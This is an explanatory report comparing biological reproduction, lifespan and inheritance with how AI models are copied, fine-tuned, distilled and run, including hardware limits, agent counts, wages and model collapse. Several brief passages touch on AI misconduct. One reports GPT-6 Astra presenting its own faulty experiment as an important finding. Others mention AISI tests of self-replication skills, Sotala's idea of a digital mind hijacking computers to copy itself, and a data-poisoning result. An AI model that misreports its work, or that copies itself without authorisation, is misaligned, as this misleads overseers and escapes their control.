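# Reproduction, lifespan and access to information in AI systems, and their effect on capability growth

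## Which biological limits are in question, and what would count as birth or death for an AI system?

People and other animals differ from artificial intelligence (AI) systems in how they come into being, how long they last and how they get their knowledge. A person has two parents, takes decades to grow up and train, and dies. Present AI systems are software, and a computer can copy the file that holds what a system has learned, store it and run it again years later. Economists and AI researchers have argued since the 1990s that this difference could let AI systems multiply and improve faster than any living thing. How far that is true depends on which biological limits don't apply to a file, and on what reproduction and death mean for one.

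### Three limits on people

Human reproduction is slow. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the average generation over that period lasted 26.9 years, which amounts to only about 9,300 generations. Older parents pass on a different mix of new mutations from younger ones, so the mutations that arose in a given period indicate how old parents were at the time. The team measured this relation in 1,247 Icelandic families and applied it to 25.3 million human gene variants whose age geneticists had already estimated.

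Needing a mate also slows population growth, an effect biologists call the twofold cost of sex. John Maynard Smith worked it out in the 1970s. If ten females that need a mate and ten that clone themselves each leave four surviving young, the cloners have 40 daughters, while the sexual females have 20 daughters and 20 sons, and the sons bear no young. At the same rate, the next generation has 160 daughters in the cloning line, and 40 daughters and 40 sons in the sexual line. The cloning line now has four times as many females, although every female had the same number of young.

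Gibson, Delph and Lively (2017), in *The two‐fold cost of sex*, measured the cost of sex in a New Zealand freshwater snail that has both sexual and asexual forms. Over four years they stocked 24 outdoor tanks with 800 young snails each and compared the parents with their offspring. Asexual snails made up 29% of the parents, and their share rose 1.60-fold in one generation. It rose less than two-fold because asexual snails were already common. If *q* is the asexual share among the parents and *c* is the cost of sex, the share among the offspring should be *cq* / (1 + *q*(*c* − 1)). With *c* = 2 and *q* = 0.29, this is 0.45, a 1.55-fold rise. Fitting the formula to all the tanks gave a cost of 2.14 (95% confidence interval 1.81 to 2.55).

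The disadvantage of sex is not always twofold. Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2016), in *A female-biased sex ratio reduces the twofold cost of sex*, found a smaller one in thrips, tiny insects whose sexual strain produces fewer males than females. *Sexual reproduction with variable mating systems can resist asexuality* lists disadvantages that sex can have besides the production of sons, including the time and energy spent finding a mate and the risk of meeting predators or parasites on the way. Yet about 71% of the juveniles in the lake that supplied the snails were sexual, so sex must bring some large advantage.

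The other two limits are that people die and that children have to relearn what their parents knew. The United Nations (2024) put life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years worldwide. To study how one demanding skill changes with age, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020), in *The life history of human foraging*, analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 hunters at 40 sites. They found that the average hunter's skill peaks at 33. It reaches 89% of its peak by 18 and stays above that level until after 56, so most of the improvement comes in the first 18 years. Strength and stamina also grow over those years, so the curve does not measure learning alone.

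### Organisms that escape some of the limits

Many organisms reproduce without a mate. Bacteria split in two, and for much of the year many female aphids bear daughters without mating. A few animals also seem not to age. The best-studied is hydra, a freshwater polyp about a centimetre long. In *Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra*, Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues (2015) followed 2,256 hydra from two closely related species for a combined 3.9 million days. The death rate was extremely low and did not rise with age, and fertility did not systematically fall. *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* cites predictions that at least 5% of a laboratory population would live past 1,000 years.

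One exception is *Hydra oligactis*, which ages in the cold. *The Bioelectrics of Immortality and Mortality in Cold-Sensitive Hydra oligactis* reports that animals kept at 10°C for 78 days had grown ovaries or testes, which in this species are a sign of irreversible ageing.

Hydra usually reproduces by budding, so it doesn't need a mate, and in most conditions it does not age. Yet an adult has at most about 100,000 cells, of twelve types, and no brain. Bacteria and aphids did not become highly intelligent either. The absence of these limits therefore cannot produce capability by itself, since copying a hydra only produces more hydra with the same abilities.

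Bacteria, aphids and hydra, however, learn very little in a lifetime, so they have little acquired knowledge to pass on. No known species combines a large capacity for learning with offspring that start out knowing what the parent knew. That combination matters most for AI, but its effects can't be observed in biology.

### What a model is

Most of the argument concerns large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A phrase such as "persistent homology" may become two tokens or several, depending on how the program splits words.

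The model contains a neural network, which is made of many simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights store the model's knowledge, and copying a model means copying the file that contains them.

Training sets the weights. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a main phase in which the network works through hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, web pages and computer code, and predicts each next token. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later phases use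 chosen examples and human ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Developers can return to it or train from it in a new direction. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) defines fine-tuning as continuing to train an already trained model instead of starting from the beginning, usually on a narrower set of examples.

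Inference is running the finished model to produce output, which does not change the weights. One running session is an instance. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, each with its own context, which is the text available to it. An instance can use anything in its context, but the context is lost when the session ends unless other software has saved it.

Animals pass on their genes but not what their brains have learned, so their young have to relearn it. This need looks very different for AI, because a model's weights hold both its inheritance and its learning, and copying them copies everything that training put there.

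### Three senses of reproduction

"Reproduction" could refer to three quite different events in the life of an AI system, and they differ greatly in cost.

Of the events that could count as birth for an AI system, starting another instance takes the fewest resources. An operator loads the same weights onto more processors, and the new instance immediately has everything the model learned in training. It has no information from other instances' sessions unless someone puts it into its context.

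Deriving a child model from a parent takes further training or calculation. A developer may fine-tune the parent, train another model to imitate the parent's output (distillation), or combine the weights of two or more trained models (model merging). The child resembles its parent but is not identical to it, so derivation is the closest of the three to biological descent. Further training sometimes damages earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

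Training a successor from scratch starts with a new network whose weights hold no knowledge. The run takes weeks or months, and the resources for developing a leading system this way now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The new model inherits nothing from the old model's weights, but its developers can reuse the training text, the code, the staff's methods and experience, and perhaps synthetic data, meaning text that older models wrote. The successor has to relearn what its predecessor knew, as a child has to relearn what its parents know, though it learns from far more text and in much less time.

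The common remark that AI systems reproduce in minutes applies to new instances but not to successors, which take longer to make. This matters for capability growth because a thousand more instances of one model all start with the same ability. Making a more capable model has generally required more training, though not always starting over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from the later phases of training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from bigger models alone. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from child models, which are cheaper to make than successors.

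### Four senses of lifespan

Death is just as ambiguous. At least four things have a beginning and an end, and they do not end together.

| What lasts | Begins when | Ends when | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session | an instance starts | the process stops | the weights, and any saved record of the session |
| The weights | a developer saves them | the last copy disappears | child models, and text the model wrote |
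| Public service | a company releases the model | the company withdraws it | the weights, if anyone keeps them |
| The hardware | an operator installs it | it fails or the operator replaces it | the weights, on other machines |

A session can end without any visible break. Software can rebuild the record of a conversation and pass it to a new instance, possibly on a different processor, and the user sees what seems to be the same character. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) calls this apparent continuity "persona persistence", and it comes more from the surrounding software than from the process that writes the replies. A developer can also withdraw a model from service while leaving its weights intact. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download its files, so the developer could not destroy every copy.

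Which of these endings counts as death depends on what one takes the AI system to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) sets out five possibilities for an experiment on whether a model's statements about itself affect its behaviour. A model's "I" might refer to the weights, the instance, the model family, a goal or a preference, and each has its own rules for when it persists and when it ceases. The family includes checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and successors, so if the system is the family, losing one set of weights need not end it.

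If death means losing everything an individual has learned, the nearest match for an AI system is the loss of every copy of its weights. Hardware failure would have the same effect only in what Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls mortal computation, where the learned values work only on the machine that learned them. By default, a smaller loss of the same kind happens whenever a session closes, because the instance loses whatever it picked up during that session.

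### Where the comparison comes from

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) listed reasons why a digital mind might outdo a human one. He used "digital mind" to mean either an upload, which is a human mind moved into software, or an artificial general intelligence, which might have little resemblance to the human psyche. A human takes nine months of gestation and two to three decades to grow up, whereas copying a digital mind would cost nothing beyond the hardware to run it, so hardware would be the main limit on the number of copies. Sotala roughly calculated that a digital mind could make 12,000 copies, assuming that each needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, that personal computers become a hundred times faster, and that the mind can hijack no more of them than the best malware of the day. He also suggested that one mind could master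 a skill and share it with all the others as a self-contained module.

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of ten advantages from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). One is duplicability, since software can quickly fill the available hardware with exact copies, while a newborn animal remembers nothing its parents learned. Another is memory sharing. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. The list also includes lifespan, because brains tire after a few hours and start to decay after a few decades, whereas microprocessors do neither.

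Sotala and Bostrom wrote before there were large language models, and their lists fit these models unevenly. Copying fits well, because a file of weights can be copied like any other file, whether or not anybody understands what is in it. Skill transfer is less certain, because Sotala made it depend on skills being modular and on minds being easy to understand and modify. The inner workings of present models remain poorly understood, and training does not sort their skills into labelled parts. Bostrom's memory sharing needs a common format, which copies of one model have, but it also assumes that the copies keep learning as they work. The weights of present models do not change during use, so pooling what instances have learned takes a further step, although Hinton has argued that identical networks can in principle share knowledge far faster than people can.

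## How is an AI system copied, and what limits the number of copies?

Sotala expected hardware to be the main limit on the number of copies of a digital mind, and so far it has been. Copying a model's weights takes minutes, but running the model occupies scarce chips, so the supply of chips limits how many instances can run at once.

### From a stored file to a running instance

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its developer stores each one in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. A network link that carries 100 gigabits (10<sup>11</sup> bits) a second can send it in 80 seconds. Real links rarely sustain their full speed, but even at a quarter of it the transfer takes under six minutes, however long the model took to train.

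The receiving computer then loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips. These chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory right beside the processor, because the processor has to reread the weights for each new token. Nvidia's GB300, a leading chip of 2026, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so a terabyte of weights fills three chips and part of a fourth. The operator splits the weights across the four chips, which run the model together.

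Once the weights are loaded, many instances can share them. The chips read the weights once to compute the next token for dozens of sessions together. But each session also needs its own memory for a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the context so that the system doesn't have to calculate them again. *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check* (Lee, 2026) points out that the speed of reading memory can limit output more than the speed of calculation.

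Operators share weights so widely because each shared copy leaves more memory for sessions. If each token of context takes 50 kilobytes of cache, though the true figure varies a great deal between models, a session with 262,000 tokens of context (about two novels' worth of text) needs 13 gigabytes. Four GB300s hold 1,152 gigabytes, and the weights take 1,000 of those, which leaves room for 11 such sessions. Eight chips hold 2,304 gigabytes and still need only one copy of the weights, so they have room for 99. Doubling the chips therefore gives nine times as many instances, and the number of instances of a popular model can far exceed the number of copies of its file.

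Agents fill this memory quickly. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and at every step it goes back over what it has read and done. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. More than 85% of the tokens that agents used there came from stored prompts. Rereading stored text takes far less computation than processing it afresh, but the stored results still occupy memory.

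Normally, an operator copies the AI system. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that models are improving in controlled tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet unaided. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute considers models currently unlikely to succeed in real conditions and has no evidence that they attempt it spontaneously.

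### Why running costs more than copying

A new instance needs no training of its own, so nearly all of its cost comes from running it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. The site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons. That is about $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

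Customers pay for this by the token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. An agent that read ten million tokens and wrote half a million in a day would cost $100, before any discount for stored text. The operator copies the weights once, but the customer pays for tokens every day the agent works.

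Money alone doesn't remove the limit on copies, because some components are in short supply. An AI chip needs a processor, HBM and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Factories could have made many more processors than there was memory for. HBM production is also hard to expand. According to the memory maker Micron, cited by Lee, HBM takes about three times as many silicon wafers as ordinary memory for the same number of bits. Epoch AI also estimated that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

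Electricity also limits the number of copies. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) presents a benchmark that replays the work of real coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power.

### How many workers could one company run?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. Epoch divided the number of tokens the models produce in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

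The analysts calculated the first number in two ways. One calculation started from OpenAI's chips for running models, which they estimated were equivalent to 480,000 H100s, enough for about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, which gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other calculation started from usage. ChatGPT probably sent 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, for a total of 16 trillion tokens. Business customers who reach the model through their own software might add a quarter as much again, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

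Nobody knows how many tokens a day of human work is equivalent to, so the analysts again tried two methods. The first used the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. The second method used finished work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had timed skilled people on software tasks and given the same tasks to models. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

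The results differ because a token of model output does not do the same amount of work as a token of human thought. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour. On the software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens to finish what a person does in that hour, so treating the two kinds of token as equal would make the estimate too high by the same factor. But GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed. Because the ratio varies by task, Epoch AI combined the two methods. The median estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

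An older approach divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. With a common guess of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the brain, this method gave about 100,000 workers for OpenAI's hardware, one seventieth of the median. That guess is very uncertain, and the method also assumes that a model needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job.

Even with this much uncertainty, the estimate gives a sense of scale. The largest employer in the world has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI laboratories together had on the order of 10,000. The estimate does not show whether more copies would bring more progress. The hardware has also grown. The 2025 calculation put OpenAI's total stock at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI later derived about 1.7 million from the company's disclosure of its data centres' electrical power.

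### How many agents could the whole industry run?

A year later, Li and Bye (2026) used a different method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Because memory limits the production of AI chips, they started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build with that memory, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They counted one continuously running session as one agent.

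With the most capable models of the time, agents running day and night would supply as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That corresponds to roughly 33 to 170 million agents running at once, since a week has 168 hours, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight Chinese model, and they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

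The figures of 7 million and 170 million can't be compared to measure growth, because they were calculated differently. The 2025 figure covers a single company's existing chips and converts output into human working days. Li and Bye covered the whole industry's chips, including many not yet built, and counted sessions without adjusting for how much work each one does. Their two results for 2027 are easier to compare, because only the model differs. The efficient model allows between 11 and 58 times as many agents as the most capable ones, so the number of copies that could run depends heavily on the model.

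The hardware might also arrive late, because data centres take time to build, or stand idle for lack of demand. Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would have revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows even faster than it has or prices fall, there will be more capacity for agents than customers will pay for.

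### How fast the ceiling rises

The number of agents that existing chips can serve is growing faster than the chips' raw computing power. Li compares the two in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, using an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for agents rose 4.6-fold, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 made up half of the peak computing power but 73% of the capacity for agents.

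Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists an October 2026 estimate that the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The human population, by comparison, grows by a little under 1% a year.

| What grows | Growth in a year | Time to double |
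|---|---|---|
| Capacity of all AI chips to run agents | 4.6-fold | about 5.5 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| World population | about 0.85% | about 80 years |

The 4.6-fold figure comes from a model of the hardware and assumes a single workload, in which each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. When Epoch AI checked the model against a real system, Kimi K3 running on GB300 chips, the system's output was about half of what the model predicted. If the error is similar for old and new chips, it affects the estimate of growth less than the estimate of the absolute number of agents.

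Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, for two reasons. First, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity had grown 4.6-fold. The total cannot keep growing that fast if the additions to it grow more slowly. Second, one GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as the H200, an Nvidia chip from the previous generation, but the next step, to the Vera Rubin platform, should bring only about a 2.2-fold increase.

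Better software and smaller models also raise the limit on the number of copies, because they let the same chips run more instances with the same ability. The price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a test gives some idea of how much. According to Epoch AI, that price has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. At the low end, a budget that pays for 1,000 instances this year pays for 9,000 equally able ones next year. Part of the fall may come from companies cutting their margins, which doesn't change how many instances a chip can run. The trend is also somewhat old, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes it for April 2023 to March 2025.

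OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, is a newer example. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer or cheaper tokens on each task. If newer models finish a job with fewer tokens, the same 19 trillion tokens amount to more digital workers.

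### Hours are not competence

*Counting AGIs*, an earlier estimate of this kind, explains that the number matters because a hundred million artificial general intelligences, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. The US had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. But the estimates for present models count hours or tokens, and don't measure whether an employer would accept the work.

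In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own daily work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, so a score of 100% means the organisation could hand the task over. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

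Epoch AI would have rejected the models' work or sent it back for revision on every one of the tasks, and a person would then have had to find and fix each mistake. The models' 65% score therefore does not mean that they can do 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Such an error causes more trouble than a missing paragraph, because the reader has to notice that the experiment itself was faulty.

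The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch AI work in November. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of capability. The trial shows that one session can't be counted as one employee, even with the best public models. It covers the work of only one research organisation, and other jobs may be easier or harder to hand over.

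Extra copies can make up for some of this. Lee describes experiments with Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, in which exploring several solutions at once raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. Many copies also help when a job divides into parts and a computer can check the results. Hindustan Times reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and that it coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. If 1,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 192,000 hours, about a century of full-time work for one person. The agents could test their code by running it. It's much harder to test whether a chart is too cluttered or an experiment is worth doing, and there a thousand copies of one model may well miss the same problems.

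### What fast copying could do to wages

If copies did meet the employee standard across most jobs, the speed of copying would affect everyone else's income. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that manufacturers can keep adding hardware for more copies as long as the copies' output pays for it. Population changes that would take people centuries could then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

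Competition between copies lowers wages. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run and does work that sells for $30, hardware owners profit by adding copies until the extra supply pushes the price down to $2. A person doing the same work then also earns $2 an hour, which is too little to live on. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, as natural resources become the limiting factor, competition could push wages down towards "machine subsistence", the cost of keeping a copy running. They add that such wages might not sustain obsolete digital minds either, because these produce less with the same hardware.

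This part of the argument depends on the copies being able to replace people across most work, whether or not they are conscious. Where a job still needs a person for some step, cheap copies can make that step more valuable, and the person's wage may rise. The argument also depends on hardware becoming plentiful. While memory is in short supply, chip owners can charge well above the cost of running their chips, which keeps the price of machine work up. Neither condition holds today, so Shulman and Bostrom's wage argument is about a later stage than the one Li and Bye describe.

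Shulman and Bostrom's argument about claims on resources also assumes that digital minds could have interests that matter morally. A digital mind might need much less than a person. In their example, if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. In a shortage, that would be a strong reason to favour the digital minds. Public support would then be hard to limit, because such claims would be what Shulman and Bostrom call "effectively insatiable". If a state paid every mind a fixed income somewhat above its running cost, a digital mind could spend the surplus on another copy, which would have the same claim to an income, and so on until the money ran out.

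They also mention a difficulty with this last step. It may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running a second time. If it is the same person, a state that pays each person once would owe the copy nothing, and copying would no longer multiply the claims. But once the two had different experiences, it would become harder to say they were still one person.

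## What is lost when a new model learns from an older one?

Copying a model's weights loses nothing, but developers usually want a new model to be smaller, cheaper or more capable than the original, and an exact copy is none of these. Weights also fit only one network design. A developer who wants a network of a different size, or who can use another company's model but can't get its weights, has to pass on the older model's knowledge through its output.

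One way for a new model to learn from an older one is distillation, in which the new model (the student) trains on the older model's (the teacher's) answers to many prompts. Synthetic data is a broader category that also includes web pages a model has rewritten as tutorials, maths problems it has worked through and whole textbooks it has written. Developers add this text to a new model's training data whether or not they want the new model to resemble the one that wrote it.

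### How acquired skills reach the next model

AI models inherit what their parents learned. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that animals also inherit what their parents acquired, but biologists rejected the idea. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, followed three lines of a small language model through six generations. Each child started with its parent's learned weights, trained on 300 examples of a new skill, such as answering science questions, and rehearsed 150 examples of the older skills. Lines that never merged with one another averaged 80% across all six skills by the end, about the same as a single model that had learned all six itself.

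Text can also pass on skills if it shows how to reach a result. To predict each line of a worked solution, the student has to learn something of the procedure behind it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six open models whose training text included model-written reasoning for 250 million maths problems. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a direct test of what such reasoning adds. The researchers trained one model, with about 600 million weights, on synthetic text alone, and another on the same questions and answers without the written reasoning. The second model's average score on open-ended tasks was lower, at 22.0% compared with 24.3%, and its score on a test of truthfulness was 9.1 points lower, but its recall of facts was hardly different.

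Human teachers also pass on skills through language. But a model can write hundreds of millions of lessons, and a student model can train on all of them.

### Model collapse

A model's output is only a sample of the information it contains. If a fact would appear once in a million pages of a teacher model's output, and the developer collects ten thousand pages, there is a 99% chance that the student model's training data won't include it. If the student then becomes the teacher of the next model, it can't pass the fact on.

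*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, a decline in models trained on the output of earlier models. The models first lose rare material. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The main cause is that each model learns from a finite sample of data. Model collapse can also occur because the network cannot represent the data fully or because the training procedure favours some patterns over others.

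The team tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on real text scored 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, their perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When every generation trained on a random 10% of the original text as well, performance fell only slightly.

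### How fast rare knowledge disappears

Sampling causes the same kind of loss in biology. In genetic drift, variants become more or less common by chance, because each generation is a finite sample of the last. Rare surnames disappear from small villages for the same reason. Several researchers had already compared model collapse to drift, and Gilestro used the comparison to calculate how much real data would be needed to limit collapse.

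In Gilestro's inheritance model, knowledge is a set of items, such as facts or skills, and each item *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the model's output. A child learns from *n* samples of its parent's output, and its own shares match those in the samples. Diversity, *H* = 1 − Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, is the chance that two items drawn at random from the output are different.

Draw two items from the child. With probability 1/*n*, both trace back to the same sample and must be identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate samples of the parent's output, which differ with probability *H*. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/*n*, and after *t* generations

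*H<sub>t</sub>* = *H*<sub>0</sub>(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

If each model learns from *n* = 200 samples of its parent's output, diversity falls by 0.5% a generation. After 100 generations 61% is left, and after 138 half is left. Rare items disappear much sooner. If an item makes up one thousandth of the parent's output, the chance that it is missing from all 200 samples is 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or 82%. Most items this rare therefore vanish in the first generation, when overall diversity has fallen by only 0.5%.

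A line of models with one parent per generation can't recover an item it has completely lost. Gilestro compares this to Muller's ratchet, the geneticist Hermann Muller's account of how harmful mutations build up in asexual populations. Once the last individual without a given mutation has died, the population can't restore the old version by mixing genes. The comparison applies only to the permanence of losses, since Gilestro's model contains no harmful mutations. Merging with a model that still has the item could restore it, as could fresh real data.

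### Why the number of real samples matters

Suppose the developer adds *m* samples of checked real data in every generation. Gilestro compares them to immigrants who keep bringing lost variants back into a small population. Let *H*\* be the diversity of the real data. As long as *m* is small beside *n*, two effects determine the outcome:

- Drift removes about *H*/*n* of diversity per generation, as before.
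- When two items are drawn from the child, the chance that at least one traces back to a real sample is about 2*m*/*n*. Such a pair differs with probability *H*\* instead of *H*, because drift leaves the average share of each item unchanged. This adds about (2*m*/*n*)(*H*\* − *H*).

Diversity stops changing when the gain equals the loss, so 2*m*(*H*\* − *H*) = *H*, which gives

*H*/*H*\* = 2*m*/(2*m* + 1).

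One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%. This approximate result doesn't depend on the size of the training set, because a larger set dilutes the real samples but slows drift by the same factor. The diversity kept therefore depends on the number of real samples rather than their percentage. For any *m* and *n*, the exact level is *H*\* · *m*(2*n* + *m* − 1) / (*n* + 2*nm* + *m*<sup>2</sup>), which also comes to 95% for *n* = 200 and *m* = 10. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one.

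A particular item can be lost even when diversity is high. An item with frequency *p* appears at least once among *m* real samples with a probability of about 1 − *e*<sup>−*mp*</sup>. An item found in one real sample in 10,000 therefore needs about 10,000 real samples per generation for a 63% chance of appearing, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Even these figures are minimums, because a single copy may be lost when the next child samples from this one.

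| Real samples per generation | Share of the data if *n* = 200 | Share of the data if *n* = 2 million | Diversity kept in the long run | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 item appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.00005% | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.0005% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.005% | over 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.5% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A limited amount of real data preserves more if the developer knows what to protect. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics. When all the real data covered one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, but only 7% survived when the same amount was spread over all ten. Gilestro also cites an experiment on data poisoning, the planting of harmful text in training data. About 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest was trained on twenty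 times as much other text as the smallest.

### A test on handwritten digits

Drift alone reduces diversity very slowly when the training set is large. With *n* samples, diversity takes about 0.69*n* generations to halve. For a million samples that is 690,000 generations, far more than any line of language models has had. But trained networks don't copy frequencies exactly, and their errors can do damage much faster.

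Gilestro trained an image generator on thirty kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some rarer than others. In each later generation, a fresh copy of the network learned only from digits drawn by the previous one. After fifteen generations, every drawing was the same blurred shape, and a separate classifier found only one of the thirty kinds. Under the drift formula, 93% of the diversity would remain after fifteen generations, even with only 200 samples in each. The network had favoured the most common kinds each time, which sped up the loss. When real digits made up about 10% of the data in each generation, all thirty kinds survived.

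At *n* = 200, the inheritance model needed only about 5% real data to keep 95% of the diversity. Other small networks in Gilestro's tests spread probability onto items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts but also produced false variants. Gilestro did not run the collapse test on large language models, so it remains uncertain how much real data they need.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

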